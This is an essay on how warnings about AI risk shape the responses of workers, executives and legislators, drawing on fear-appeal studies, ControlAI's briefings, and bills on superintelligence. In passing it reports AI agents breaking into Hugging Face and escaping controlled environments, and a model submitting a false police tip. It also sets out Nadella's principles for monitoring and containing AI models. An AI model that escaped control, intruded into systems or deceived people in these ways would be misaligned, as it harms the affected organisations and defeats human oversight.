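In an experiment published by Allen Johnston and Merrill Warkentin in 2010, staff and students at an American university read a message that described the threat from spyware and recommended software to remove it. They were more willing to use the software if they thought it worked, if they felt able to use it and if people around them would approve. But those who thought spyware was a more severe threat tended to have less confidence in the software and in their ability to use it. Readers of the "Doomsday" packet about AI similarly lost confidence in safety testing. An employer who makes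 an AI threat sound enormous may leave workers with less confidence in the next rule and in their ability to follow it.

Johnston and Warkentin measured only what people intended to do. Scott Boss and colleagues complained in 2015 that this was typical. Among the security studies they reviewed that used the standard theory, only one had varied the fear appeal, and none had measured actual behaviour. They ran two experiments with students, one on backing up data and one on anti-malware software, giving some a strong fear appeal and others a weak one. The theory explained behaviour better when the appeal was strong. This is evidence against the claim that workplace warnings should never use fear, although both protective actions were easy and the participants weren't employees worried about their jobs.

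A 2013 field experiment by Anthony Vance and colleagues is more useful to someone writing a memo. It studied 354 people choosing a password for a real website. Neither a fixed warning about weak passwords nor a password-strength meter had a significant effect. An interactive warning, which responded as people typed, led to significantly stronger passwords. People who saw it learned that their own password was weak while they could still change it.

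Employees may also care less about a danger to the company than a danger to themselves. Johnston, Warkentin and Mikko Siponen tested this in 2015 by giving hypothetical scenarios to employees of a Finnish city government. A warning made people more willing to comply when it also mentioned informal consequences, such as the disapproval of colleagues. Mentioning disapproval might work in a warning about lost laptops, but a similar warning about AI could easily teach people to keep quiet about how they use it.

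Karen Renaud and Marc Dupuis are more sceptical of fear. Their 2019 literature review found that researchers disagreed about whether fear appeals were advisable, and tested them in such different ways that it was hard to recommend anything. They later urged companies to stop scaring employees about cybersecurity. That advice goes further than the experiments support, since several found that a threat helps people who trust the remedy. But Renaud and Dupuis are right that a company has to keep working with its staff afterwards, and an experiment that ends after one session can't measure the resentment that may follow.

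Here are two invented memos. One reads: "Careless use of AI could destroy this company. Be vigilant." The other reads: "Don't put customers' names into a public chatbot, because we can't get them back. Use the approved chatbot on your desktop. If you've already put names into a public one, tell the security team today and you won't be disciplined." An employee who reads the first memo learns that AI is dangerous but not which uses are safe. She may stop using AI altogether, or carry on and hope nobody notices.

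### Job fears and honesty about using AI

Many employees hide their use of AI. In a 2024 survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries by Microsoft and LinkedIn, 52% of those who used AI at work were reluctant to admit using it for their most important tasks, and 53% worried that using it for such tasks made them look replaceable. A year later, researchers at the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG found that 57% of employees in a 47-country survey had hidden their use of AI and presented its work as their own.

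Fear of losing their jobs is only one possible reason workers keep quiet about using AI. In experiments with over 4,000 people, published in 2025, Jessica Reif, Richard Larrick and Jack Soll found that people judged colleagues who used AI to be lazier and less competent than those who used other kinds of help. Employees expected to be judged this way, so even someone with a secure job might not mention using AI.

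In 2018 David Brougham and Jarrod Haar surveyed 120 employees in New Zealand and found that those who thought smart technology could take over their job were less committed to their employer and more inclined to leave. The survey can't establish cause, because unhappy employees may have been quicker to see a threat. Kai Chi Yam and colleagues (2023) combined surveys with experiments. They found that exposure to robots made people feel less secure, and linked that insecurity to burnout and rudeness at work. People felt less insecure after an exercise in which they thought about their own values.

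None of these studies randomly assigned employees to hear that AI would replace them and then checked how honestly they reported using it. Still, an employer takes an obvious risk if it tells staff that AI will replace them and, in the same month, asks them to report how they use it. A company that wants to know where its staff are using AI badly depends on them to say so, and they won't if they think their answers will be used to plan redundancies.

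Executives also give staff contradictory messages about AI. Hindustan Times reports that Ford's head, Jim Farley, said in 2025 that AI would replace half of all white-collar workers in the United States. Ford has since hired several hundred engineers because of concerns about the quality of automated work. Amazon's chief executive said that AI would shrink the workforce, but the company then said that 16,000 layoffs were unrelated to adopting AI. Employees who hear such contradictions might reasonably discount the next announcement, whether it is frightening or cheerful.

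### Treating AI models as insider risks

Warnings to employers about dangerous AI use quite different language. On 10 October 2026 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, published an essay arguing that companies should treat advanced AI models as insider risks, the term security teams use for people who already have access to a company's systems and could damage it. Financial Express' *'Insider risks'* quotes his argument that the models needn't be malicious, because any capable actor with access to important systems "can make mistakes or be compromised".

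The comparison suggests a set of procedures, because companies already know how to limit what a powerful employee can do. NDTV Profit's *'AI Models Must Be Governed Like Insider Threats'* (2026) sets out Nadella's seven principles:

- Diversity: no important outcome depends on a single model, and no model checks its own work.
- Observation: every meaningful action leaves a record that people can read and the model can't tamper with.
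- Verification: the company keeps testing the whole system, including against attacks and failures.
- Independent controls: the company decides what a model may access and do, and the model can't give itself more permissions.
- Independent audits: the people checking a model don't rely on that model for their evidence.
- Containment: the company assumes that a model is compromised, and an authorised person can always pause it or shut it down in the middle of a task.
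- Disclosure: the company promptly tells those affected when something goes wrong and shares what it learned.

The principle about diversity rests on ordinary reasoning that a finance director can follow without any view about superintelligence. Suppose one model wrongly approves one payment in a hundred, and a second model catches nine out of ten of those mistakes. One payment in a thousand then goes wrong. If both models have the same blind spot and the second catches only half the mistakes, one payment in two hundred goes wrong.

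For most employers this is probably a more useful warning than one about extinction. The danger is to the company itself, the work falls to a department that already exists, and no one has to give up the product. In *Treat your AI models as insider risk*, Neely (2026), who advises companies, argues for adopting AI the way a bank hires, with a clear identity and limited authority for each agent, and says explicitly that none of this is a reason to adopt more slowly.

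People who fear extinction will see that as its weakness. Nadella's principles cover how a company should contain the models it uses, but they don't require anyone to stop building more dangerous ones. A company could follow all seven while its subscriptions fund the race to superintelligence. The principles also protect a company mainly from its own agents. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from inside OpenAI, so Hugging Face's control over its own models wouldn't have stopped them. An emergency brake is also less reassuring if the model can anticipate it.

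The two kinds of warning overlap. Nadella's essay followed a series of incidents that, according to *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella calls for 'emergency brake' on advanced AI* (Mijares Torres, 2026), included several hacks and a false tip that an Anthropic model submitted in a police homicide case. Someone who expects an AI takeover and someone who worries about a leaked customer database could both want tamper-proof records and a way to stop a model mid-task.

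There is very little evidence that the framing changes what employers do. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella warns of AI insider risks, seeks stronger safety controls* mentions support from Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, and Aaron Levie, head of the software company Box. Praise from a colleague and a fellow technology executive doesn't show that a hospital or an insurer has added safety controls. Microsoft also sells both AI and security software, so it gains if customers decide they need plenty of both. That gives listeners a reason to check the advice, though the advice mostly matches how security teams treat people.

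### Employees who warn AI companies

People who warn about AI from inside the companies often know the systems well and have extinction in mind. In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter on the "right to warn". They listed risks ranging from entrenched inequality to loss of control and human extinction, but their requests were much more modest than a halt to AI development. They asked companies to stop using agreements that forbid criticism, let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and independent experts, support open criticism, and not retaliate against people who go public when other channels fail.

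All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, which was stronger evidence of the need for protection than any argument in it. The letter's effect is harder to judge. OpenAI had already promised, after press coverage in May, to release former staff from their non-disparagement agreements. California has since given legal protection to whistleblowers at AI companies, but the letter was one of many influences on that law.

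Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused it and OpenAI, where he had also worked, of "gambling with our lives". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* quotes him as saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives soften this in public. He urged staff at the labs to "call for different conditions", and suggested that slowing the race might require agreements between rivals or a temporary ban on some advances. According to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), his posts reached 100 million people.

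Industry leaders responded quickly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Four days after the resignation, Amodei published an essay calling for slower development. Mint's *NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang rejects ‘AI will end the world’ claim* reports that Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed, and that Altman promised to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic gave six people from METR such access in October, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors in November.

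This is the best case for plain language in any workplace, but it doesn't prove that Coxon's words caused the change. Amodei had already called for a freeze in June over AI's ability to improve itself, and his September essay gave that ability and the Hugging Face incident as reasons. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks. Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm* reports that Amodei agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, but insisted that Anthropic was a "more responsible player". Coxon may have made it easier for these executives to say aloud what they already believed, as ControlAI hopes a public statement will do for legislators.

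Executives who didn't believe the warning were unmoved by it. In Financial Express' *‘Scaring people is unnecessary’*, Nvidia's Huang puts the chance of the world ending in 2030 at zero and calls it irresponsible to frighten people. Amazon declined to support an industry-wide slowdown and said it saw no need to choose between progress and safety. Nvidia sells chips to the labs and Amazon rents them computers, so both would lose business if the labs slowed down, but Anthropic and OpenAI might too. These few public statements aren't enough to separate the warning's effect from what each executive already thought or stood to gain.

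No experiment seems to have randomly assigned executives to different warnings about AI, and recruiting enough of them would be difficult. Historical cases suggest that staff can change a company's decisions when it can't easily do without them. In 2018 several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Altman, whom it had just dismissed, and he was back within days. This shows how much leverage the staff of an AI lab can have, although the protest had nothing to do with a warning about AI.

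Few other employees have that leverage. A payroll clerk who thinks the firm's new AI agent can move too much money won't achieve much by threatening to resign, and her colleagues probably wouldn't take her seriously if she mentioned extinction. She could instead tell the head of security that the agent has more access than any human in the department and that nobody knows how to switch it off.

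## What legislators respond to

Campaigners mostly have to learn what persuades legislators from their own meetings with them or from other campaigners' reports. The main exception is an experiment from late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT's release, in which two political scientists and an AI think tank emailed every state legislator in the United States.

### Emails to 7,300 offices

In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023), more than 7,300 legislative offices each got one of six emails, chosen at random. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information with a fact sheet, and the control emails only described the think tank that sent them. Each kind had one version about technological competition and another about ethics. The competition story was about the growing rivalry between the United States and China, and the ethics story was about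 Robert Williams, whom police arrested by mistake because of facial recognition.

The emails also invited legislators to a webinar on AI. An office counted as engaged if someone there clicked a link to further material, registered for the webinar or attended it. Expert information raised engagement by 28% over the control emails and stories raised it by 34%, a difference too small to show that stories are better. Schiff and Schiff found that the ethical emails did as well as the economic ones, regardless of party.

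These percentages are relative increases. If 10 in 100 offices responded to a control email (an invented figure), 13 or 14 would respond to one with a story. A click also doesn't show how a legislator would vote, and an assistant may well have been the one clicking.

Still, the experiment found that stories of present harms with identifiable victims, such as a wrongful arrest, got legislators' attention about as well as facts did, even though the subject was technical. But neither story was about extinction, and in 2021 an email about AI was probably a novelty. Novelty may have helped, since offices in states that hadn't yet passed an AI law engaged more. Legislatures with more staff also engaged more, perhaps because their staff had more time to read the email.

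### Inside a ControlAI briefing

At ControlAI's request, British politicians sign a statement that begins by warning of extinction. Signing takes more commitment than a click, so this campaign is the strongest counterexample to the claim that extinction warnings fail.

Signatories note that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads have said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They welcome specialised AI for science and medicine but warn that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI systems.

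Legislators signed, despite early predictions that nobody would. By mid-May 2025, García Martínez had briefed over 70 members of the British and devolved legislatures, and one in three had signed. The number of signatories had passed 100 by December 2025, when City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags* named a former defence secretary and a former environment minister among the leaders. It was over 125 in July 2026, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026).

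A briefing lasts about 45 minutes and has roughly five parts:

1. Who is worried. García Martínez starts with the list of people who signed the Center for AI Safety's statement.
2. A plain explanation. She avoids jargon and says that AI is "grown, not built". Engineers write ordinary software line by line, but an AI model learns from huge amounts of data, and its developers understand little of what goes on inside it.
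3. Signs that voters care. She cites a YouGov poll for ControlAI in which 79% of Britons supported a national AI regulator and 87% wanted developers to prove that systems are safe before release. She also brings press articles, which parliamentarians often ask to keep.
4. Other dangerous industries. Companies have to show that a bridge, a medicine or an aircraft is safe before the public uses it, and she asks why AI should be different.
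5. A specific request, which is to support the statement publicly.

The plain explanation matters because most of these politicians knew little about AI. García Martínez estimates that 80–85% were only somewhat familiar with it, and few had staff with time to research it. One staffer thought ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes". A parliamentarian assumed that a company's board would stop any project with unacceptable risks. They lacked a reason to think that the technology was powerful or that its makers might fail to control it, but neither was too frightened to listen.

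García Martínez also wants politicians to be able to explain the danger in their own words, since colleagues and constituents will ask why they signed. A detailed argument may persuade a politician in the meeting but be forgotten by the next day.

The comparison with other industries is persuasive because anyone who rejects it has to argue either that aircraft standards are too strict or that AI is less dangerous than aircraft. Its weakness is that nobody knows how to test a superintelligence the way engineers test a bridge. The comparison is therefore a better argument for forbidding a system until its developers can prove it safe than for trusting inspectors to keep everyone safe.

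The request for action may be the most important part of a briefing. During one briefing, a parliamentarian interrupted García Martínez to ask what could be done, saying, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." In Witte's terms, the parliamentarian accepted the threat and was looking for efficacy. García Martínez has since raised possible next steps earlier in her briefings.

Unlike most of the public, legislators can question a minister, speak in a debate or propose an amendment within weeks. This could be why some of them respond to a warning that does little to mobilise voters, although nobody has tested that explanation.

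### How much the signatures show

The most detailed assessment of the campaign, by lgonza and a co-author, is only loosely independent. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI, and much of their data comes from ControlAI. They disclose that some ControlAI staff helped found the group and that ControlAI commented on a draft.

ControlAI counted 125 signatories on 5 May 2026, after about sixteen months and more than 160 meetings. About 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a meeting. If that rate applies to all 160 or so meetings, about 78 signatures came from meetings, and the other 47 or so came from politicians who signed before a meeting or without one.

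The rate also seems to have risen. If a third of the first 70 signed, roughly 6 in 10 of the later ones must have signed to bring the overall rate to 48.5%. These figures are rough, since some meetings were follow-ups or included only staff. ControlAI would attribute the rise to common knowledge, since dozens of colleagues had already signed. But by then, supporters were also introducing colleagues to ControlAI, and people tend to introduce colleagues who think as they do. ControlAI could separate the two explanations by showing the list of existing supporters to a random half of the politicians it meets.

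García Martínez wrote in early 2026 that the message was spreading "faster and faster". Debates and parliamentary questions did increase, but signatures did not come in faster. ControlAI took about a year to pass 100 signatures, or roughly eight a month. It then gained at most 25 more in the five months to May, or at most about five a month. It may have held fewer introductory meetings in that period, or it may already have reached most of the politicians who were easy to persuade.

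lgonza and the co-author compare ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and find it among the fastest. Zero Hour, a climate group, needed about five and a half years to win over 246 parliamentarians. However, only 93 of ControlAI's signatories sat at Westminster, and about half of those were members of the unelected House of Lords. That leaves around 46 MPs, or 7% of the House of Commons. The People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on membership of the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about twelve months. It did have a wealthy chairman and a cause that most voters already supported.

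Selection is a bigger problem than the arithmetic. The politicians who accept an invitation to hear about the dangers of AI are probably more worried or more curious than those who ignore it. ControlAI also didn't brief a random half of them about jobs or children for comparison. Its record shows that the word "extinction" doesn't put off every serious politician, but a softer statement might have attracted 300 names, or led more signatories to act afterwards.

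Signing is also easy for a politician because it doesn't commit them to a particular vote. The wording makes it easier still, since signatories only have to say that eminent people have called the risk a priority, not that AI could kill everyone. They also ask the government for something it had already promised, which a Labour MP can do without attacking the party.

Some had other reasons for joining the campaign. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads the campaign there, told Ahmed that AI companies were racing towards a technology they admit could be an existential threat. But she also complained that Britain was falling behind in AI development, and her idea of success included large investments in British AI.

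ControlAI's British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, but lgonza and the co-author credit those emails with only five to ten of the signatures. García Martínez thinks the emails also made the issue more salient to MPs. She also credits events outside the campaign, especially sexualised deepfakes and the visible speed of AI progress. So even in this campaign, deepfakes, a present harm, made some politicians more willing to listen.

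### From a statement to a bill

Several supporters have done more than sign. The House of Lords debated superintelligence twice in January 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026) records Lord Fairfax asking ministers to protect humanity from risks "including extinction" and saying he feared they might have only five years to do so.

The second debate was about an international moratorium. A speaker in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) cited Mary Warnock's committee on fertility treatment, which proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research long before longer experiments were possible. The comparison is useful to legislators because it offers a British precedent for banning something nobody can do yet, which is easier to act on than an estimate of the chance of extinction.

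In March, Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports the campaign, proposed an amendment that would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* reports support from more than ten MPs of different parties. On 8 September, Sobel introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which ControlAI drafted.

The bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by evading or overriding the people in charge. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* explains that the bill would also restrict work leading up to such systems, create criminal offences punishable by prison, and require the government to seek a worldwide ban.

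Sobel argued for it mostly on national security grounds. He told MPs that superintelligence would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres" and that Britain needed to "take back control", the slogan of the campaign to leave the European Union. In PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, he opens with the Hugging Face attack and keeps returning to security, though he also mentions that scientists and company heads have warned of extinction.

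This still describes loss of control plainly, so it isn't the softening that MIRI objects to. But it presents the danger as one that Parliament already has ministers, committees and laws to handle. An MP who finds it hard to discuss human extinction at a constituency meeting can comfortably talk about hostile powers.

The bill is unlikely to become law because it is a private member's bill, which an MP introduces without the government, and these rarely pass. *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that ministers refused to support the bill but were considering narrower measures on national security. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that on 11 September more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to change his mind. The bill was listed twelfth on the agenda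 for 13 November (UK Parliament, 2026), and MPs seldom get that far down the list.

The letter suggests that the earlier signatures reflected some real support. It called for a ban, which goes much further than the statement, yet more than 70 members of Parliament signed it, compared with the 93 who had signed the statement by May. But some of the 70 may not have signed the statement, and signing a letter also takes little effort.

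ControlAI has had much less access to ministers, who make most of these decisions. Ministers held at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other industry supporters from late 2024 to the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI, according to records found by lgonza and a co-author. They point out that ministers meet companies for many legitimate reasons.

In late November, Burnham came much closer to ControlAI's description of the danger, though not to its remedy. He told a parliamentary committee that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and that the world was near a tipping point. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports that he found it "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in prominence since he took office in July. He also said it wasn't "all doom" and that he didn't want to be alarmist.

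10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for other countries to accept, none of which is a ban. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check their work, and AI should serve the public good.

It's hard to say how much of this is due to ControlAI. The group had briefed the prime minister's office, but that was before Burnham arrived. He based his warning on a letter from the government's AI Security Institute, and a cyberattack involving AI had just disrupted the ministry that pays pensions and benefits. In September, Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic in the same week as Sobel's bill. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* describes MPs questioning Burnham about AI on the day Coxon's colleague Evan Hubinger put the risk of human extinction within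 a decade at over 10%. ControlAI may have prepared some MPs to take such events seriously, but the events might have alarmed them anyway.

### Congress

ControlAI reports that in the United States it has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff since mid-2025, and that constituents have sent over 195,000 messages to elected officials. Most of the briefings were with staff. By lgonza's count, the group had met 18 members in person in about nine months, along with staff from more than 90 offices. In Britain, 126 of its first 140 briefings were with the politicians themselves. Staff influence what a member reads and hears, but they can't publicly commit the member to anything.

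Members of both parties have raised the extreme risks themselves. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Office of Rep. Dave Min, 2026) describes a roundtable that a subcommittee of the House Oversight Committee held with company executives and academics on 16 April 2026. Most of the worries there, though, were about the present or near future. One Democrat was afraid that federal workers were putting sensitive data into chatbots, and a Republican asked about pornographic images of real people. Another Republican worried that a model might refuse on moral grounds to let the American military use lethal force.

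Then Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican and former Navy SEAL, asked whether anyone on the panel thought "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank, replied that he didn't think AI would kill us, but that the government should seriously fund safety research. The exchange is a small example of people agreeing on a measure even though they disagree about whether AI could cause extinction.

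Many of those present were uneasy about Mythos, a model that Anthropic had just restricted to selected customers because it can break into computer systems. Limiting sales may cost a company money, which makes it a different kind of evidence from an executive's forecast. It might persuade some of the conservatives who distrust company leaders' warnings.

Lawmakers in Washington have also attended a closed demonstration of AI models without their usual safeguards. Such a demonstration lets legislators see what a model will do without relying on an expert's word. But it mostly shows how people could misuse a model, which is a different danger from a model escaping control. And when a demonstration is private, outsiders can't check how representative the examples were.

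Legislators have responded publicly to real incidents. In September, ten House members from both parties asked their leaders to speed up bills on AI oversight, citing agents that had escaped from controlled environments, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that John Kennedy, a Republican senator from Louisiana, tried and failed the same month to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent. One objection defeats such a request, so the failure doesn't show how many senators opposed the bill.

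Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went furthest with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban AI that surpasses people in most fields or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause development of the most advanced systems until a new federal department writes safety rules, and some violations could bring 20 years in prison. Employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a Google DeepMind engineer who thinks the current path will most likely lead to an existential catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) describes the bill as unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

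The midterms may have improved those odds slightly. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that Democrats won both chambers. But many Democrats haven't endorsed a ban, and President Trump could veto one. The bills were still in committee in November.

Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, was one of the original House sponsors of the ban on superintelligence. Five months earlier, at the April roundtable, she had talked about the use of AI in the war with Iran, its energy consumption and the climate. Her sponsorship doesn't establish that starting with present harms persuaded her, because she may have had both kinds of worry all along, and the Hugging Face attack, which came in between, may have influenced her.

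### A ban that nobody could enforce

The city council of Bloomington, Indiana, voted 7–0 in 2026 to ban superintelligence. The ordinance's author, Dave Rollo, called it a response to "an existential risk" and admitted that the city couldn't currently enforce it. He hoped other cities would follow.

Mayor Kerry Thomson announced in November that she would veto the ban. According to Indiana Public Media's *Mayor Thomson vetoes superintelligence ordinance* (2026), she accepted that AI carries risks but asked how the city would identify a violation and what powers it had. She was especially troubled that enforcement might mean monitoring people's private digital activity. People on social media had already mocked the ordinance.

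Seven council members voted for a law based on existential risk and none voted against it, which is more than Sobel or Sanders has achieved. But they risked little by supporting it, since no company is likely to build superintelligence in Bloomington. The mayor objected to the remedy. A campaigner could have prepared for that objection by asking the council for something within its powers, such as a resolution urging Congress to act or a rule on how the city uses AI.

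### Advice for citizens

Campaigners have turned ControlAI's experience into instructions for volunteers. The *Meeting Cheat Sheet* divides a half-hour meeting into two minutes for thanks and introductions, five for who is concerned, seven for key ideas, eight for solutions, and the rest for questions and requests. The first request is modest, a briefing for the legislator on AI risks. The others are a ban on superintelligence through the national security agencies and an international treaty.

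Volunteers are told not to "lead with doom". They first show a legislator a list of people who signed a warning about extinction, so the danger comes up within minutes, but they attribute it to people the legislator may respect and then spend longer on solutions than on the list. That order fits the research on fear appeals reasonably well.

Some of the suggested answers could damage a volunteer's credibility. If a legislator objects that experts disagree, the guide suggests replying that they disagree only about the size and timing of the risk, and that even the lowest estimate is 10%. The 10% claim is false, since the median estimate among AI researchers surveyed in 2023 was 5%. The guide also describes ControlAI's 140 British briefings as congressional. A well-informed legislative aide who catches either mistake will have good reason to doubt everything else the volunteer says. García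 Martínez herself recommends admitting the limits of one's knowledge, because politicians are used to confident people who want something from them.

### What officials say in surveys

Surveys of officials avoid the selection bias in ControlAI's meetings, although officials still choose whether to answer. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials of American counties, cities and townships in spring 2022 and 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys.

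| View | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The government should regulate AI | 56% | 74% |
| Democrats who agree | 75% | 84% |
| Republicans who agree | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |
| AI's overall impact up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |

Officials became both gloomier about AI and more supportive of regulation. The second survey ran in May and June 2023, soon after the pause letter and around the time of the Center for AI Safety's statement. The warnings evidently didn't stop support for regulation from growing, but ChatGPT could have caused the whole increase.

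Of the officials surveyed, 83% expected AI to increase surveillance between 2025 and 2050, and 69% expected more misinformation. Nearly half thought it would reduce jobs in their community. They were much less sure about international dangers, and about a quarter answered "don't know" when asked whether AI would make a war between great powers more likely. A warning about global catastrophe would therefore have to begin by explaining the danger, unlike a warning about surveillance, which would confirm what most officials already believed.

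Fifty-two percent didn't feel well enough informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% did. This fits García Martínez's impression of British politicians, who were glad to have a chance to ask "silly questions". A frightening message without an explanation makes someone in that position more worried but no better able to act.

Democrats and Republicans had similar expectations of what AI would do but differed more over policy. They might therefore agree about a danger and still disagree about the law. Campaigners who meet resistance from Republicans may be tempted to make the warning more alarming, when Republicans are objecting to the proposed law and not to the warning.

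Seventy-two percent of the officials favoured rules to ensure that AI systems are safe, robust and fair, and 76% favoured retraining. But 58% rejected a universal basic income, although many of them expected AI to reduce jobs and incomes. These officials don't vote on national law and answered more than three years ago, so their answers are a better guide to how officials think than to how many would support a particular rule today.

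### How AI becomes partisan

American state legislators often worked together on AI at first. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied this early period through a survey of 129 legislative offices in 44 states and four debates over laws that passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They identify four things that can set the parties against each other:

- The definition of the problem. Legislators may see AI as a new question, or as part of an old quarrel such as the one over racial bias in policing.
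- The policy tool. A group that studies AI rarely divides the parties, but a new regulator or a tax on robots easily can.
- The people who speak for it. Both parties tended to accept academics, while civil rights groups or technology executives can put one party on its guard.
- The area of policy. Some areas, such as criminal justice, already divide the parties much more than others, such as planning for natural disasters.

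Because AI didn't clearly belong to any one area of policy, supporters of AI laws could present a bill as a matter for whichever area was least divided. Jacobson and colleagues call this tactic "subsystem shopping". It became harder as lobbyists coordinated better and legislators moved from study groups to stricter rules.

Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted answered the survey. Jacobson and colleagues also chose laws that had passed, so their cases can't show how often the same tactics failed. Their account of a narrowing window can be consistent with the survey of local officials, in which the gap between the parties on regulating AI halved from 32 points to 16, because it is easier to agree that the government should regulate AI than to agree on who should do it and with what powers.

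Extinction risk has the advantage of belonging to neither party's traditional agenda. A Republican asked about it at the roundtable, and another Republican wrote the emergency shutdown bill. The remedies are more likely to divide the parties. Sanders and Casar want a new federal department with the power to approve AI systems, and many Republicans would oppose a new department whatever it regulated. Fewer of them might oppose a bill that gave the job to an existing security agency, though it could worry Democrats who distrust those agencies under Trump.

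Party leaders are also telling their members what to think. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a "strong and smart" president. A Republican who supports strict rules therefore has to contradict him. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* quotes Ansari's demand that a pause and a ban go to the "top of the Democratic agenda" on the first day of the new Congress. That could win over Democrats who hadn't thought much about superintelligence, but it also presents the ban to Republicans as a Democratic cause.

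García Martínez found that a British politician's party mattered less than whether they knew about computing, had worked on similar problems or had a child in the technology industry. Labour, Conservative, Liberal Democrat and Scottish National Party politicians all signed the September letter. But British campaigners have so far asked mostly for signatures, and the parties haven't had to vote on the costs of a ban.

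## Whether campaigns on present harms lead to laws on catastrophic risk

Public pressure over jobs or children protects people against catastrophe only if the laws it produces also restrain the most powerful AI systems. The case for campaigning on present harms depends on this link. American states have passed binding AI laws on both present harms and catastrophic risk, so their record can help test it.

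Trippenbach and colleagues call this pressure "policy demand". When many groups complain about different AI harms, they expect politicians to adopt measures that go beyond any single complaint. Public anger about chatbots and suicide, for example, could lead to:

- safety testing before a company releases a model
- independent audits
- liability when AI does harm
- transparency rules and protection for whistleblowers.

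An auditor who already has the right to inspect a company's models for dangers to children could later look for signs that a model might escape its developers' control.

The paper compares this with environmental policy, where separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into one lasting agenda. The US Clean Air Act is probably the best example of the hoped-for result. Congress passed it in 1970 mainly because of smog, but wrote it to cover air pollutants in general, and in 2007 the Supreme Court ruled that these included greenhouse gases. That took 37 years, much longer than most people who fear superintelligence think we have.

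Trippenbach and colleagues don't think campaigns on present harms automatically lead to laws on catastrophic risk. They warn that a campaign could stall after winning only age limits for chatbots or symbolic bans. Parental controls and content warnings might calm the public without giving the government any new ability to oversee AI, and companies might dismiss the whole campaign as a moral panic.

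### A chatbot law that lost its audits

California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed in October 2025, regulates companion chatbots. Bereaved parents were central to the campaign for it. Megan Garcia, Sewell Setzer's mother, called for the bill at a press conference and testified at several hearings, according to Senator Steve Padilla, one of its authors. Padilla also wrote to every member of the legislature after learning of Adam Raine's death.

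An earlier version of SB 243 required independent audits, one of the measures Trippenbach and colleagues hope for. Amendments in early September replaced the audits with self-reporting and exempted some video games and smart speakers, according to the California Legislature's official analysis, *SENATE THIRD READING SB 243* (2025). The Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns for stricter technology laws, withdrew its support and called what remained little more than "value signaling".

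The final law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), has these main duties:

- Companies must tell users that a chatbot isn't human if a reasonable person might think it was.
- They must have a published procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts.
- They must remind users they know to be minors to take a break every three hours.
- From July 2027 they must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention.

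People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The law requires some transparency and imposes some liability, but it doesn't require testing or audits. It also excludes bots that companies use only for internal research, so it wouldn't have applied to the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face.

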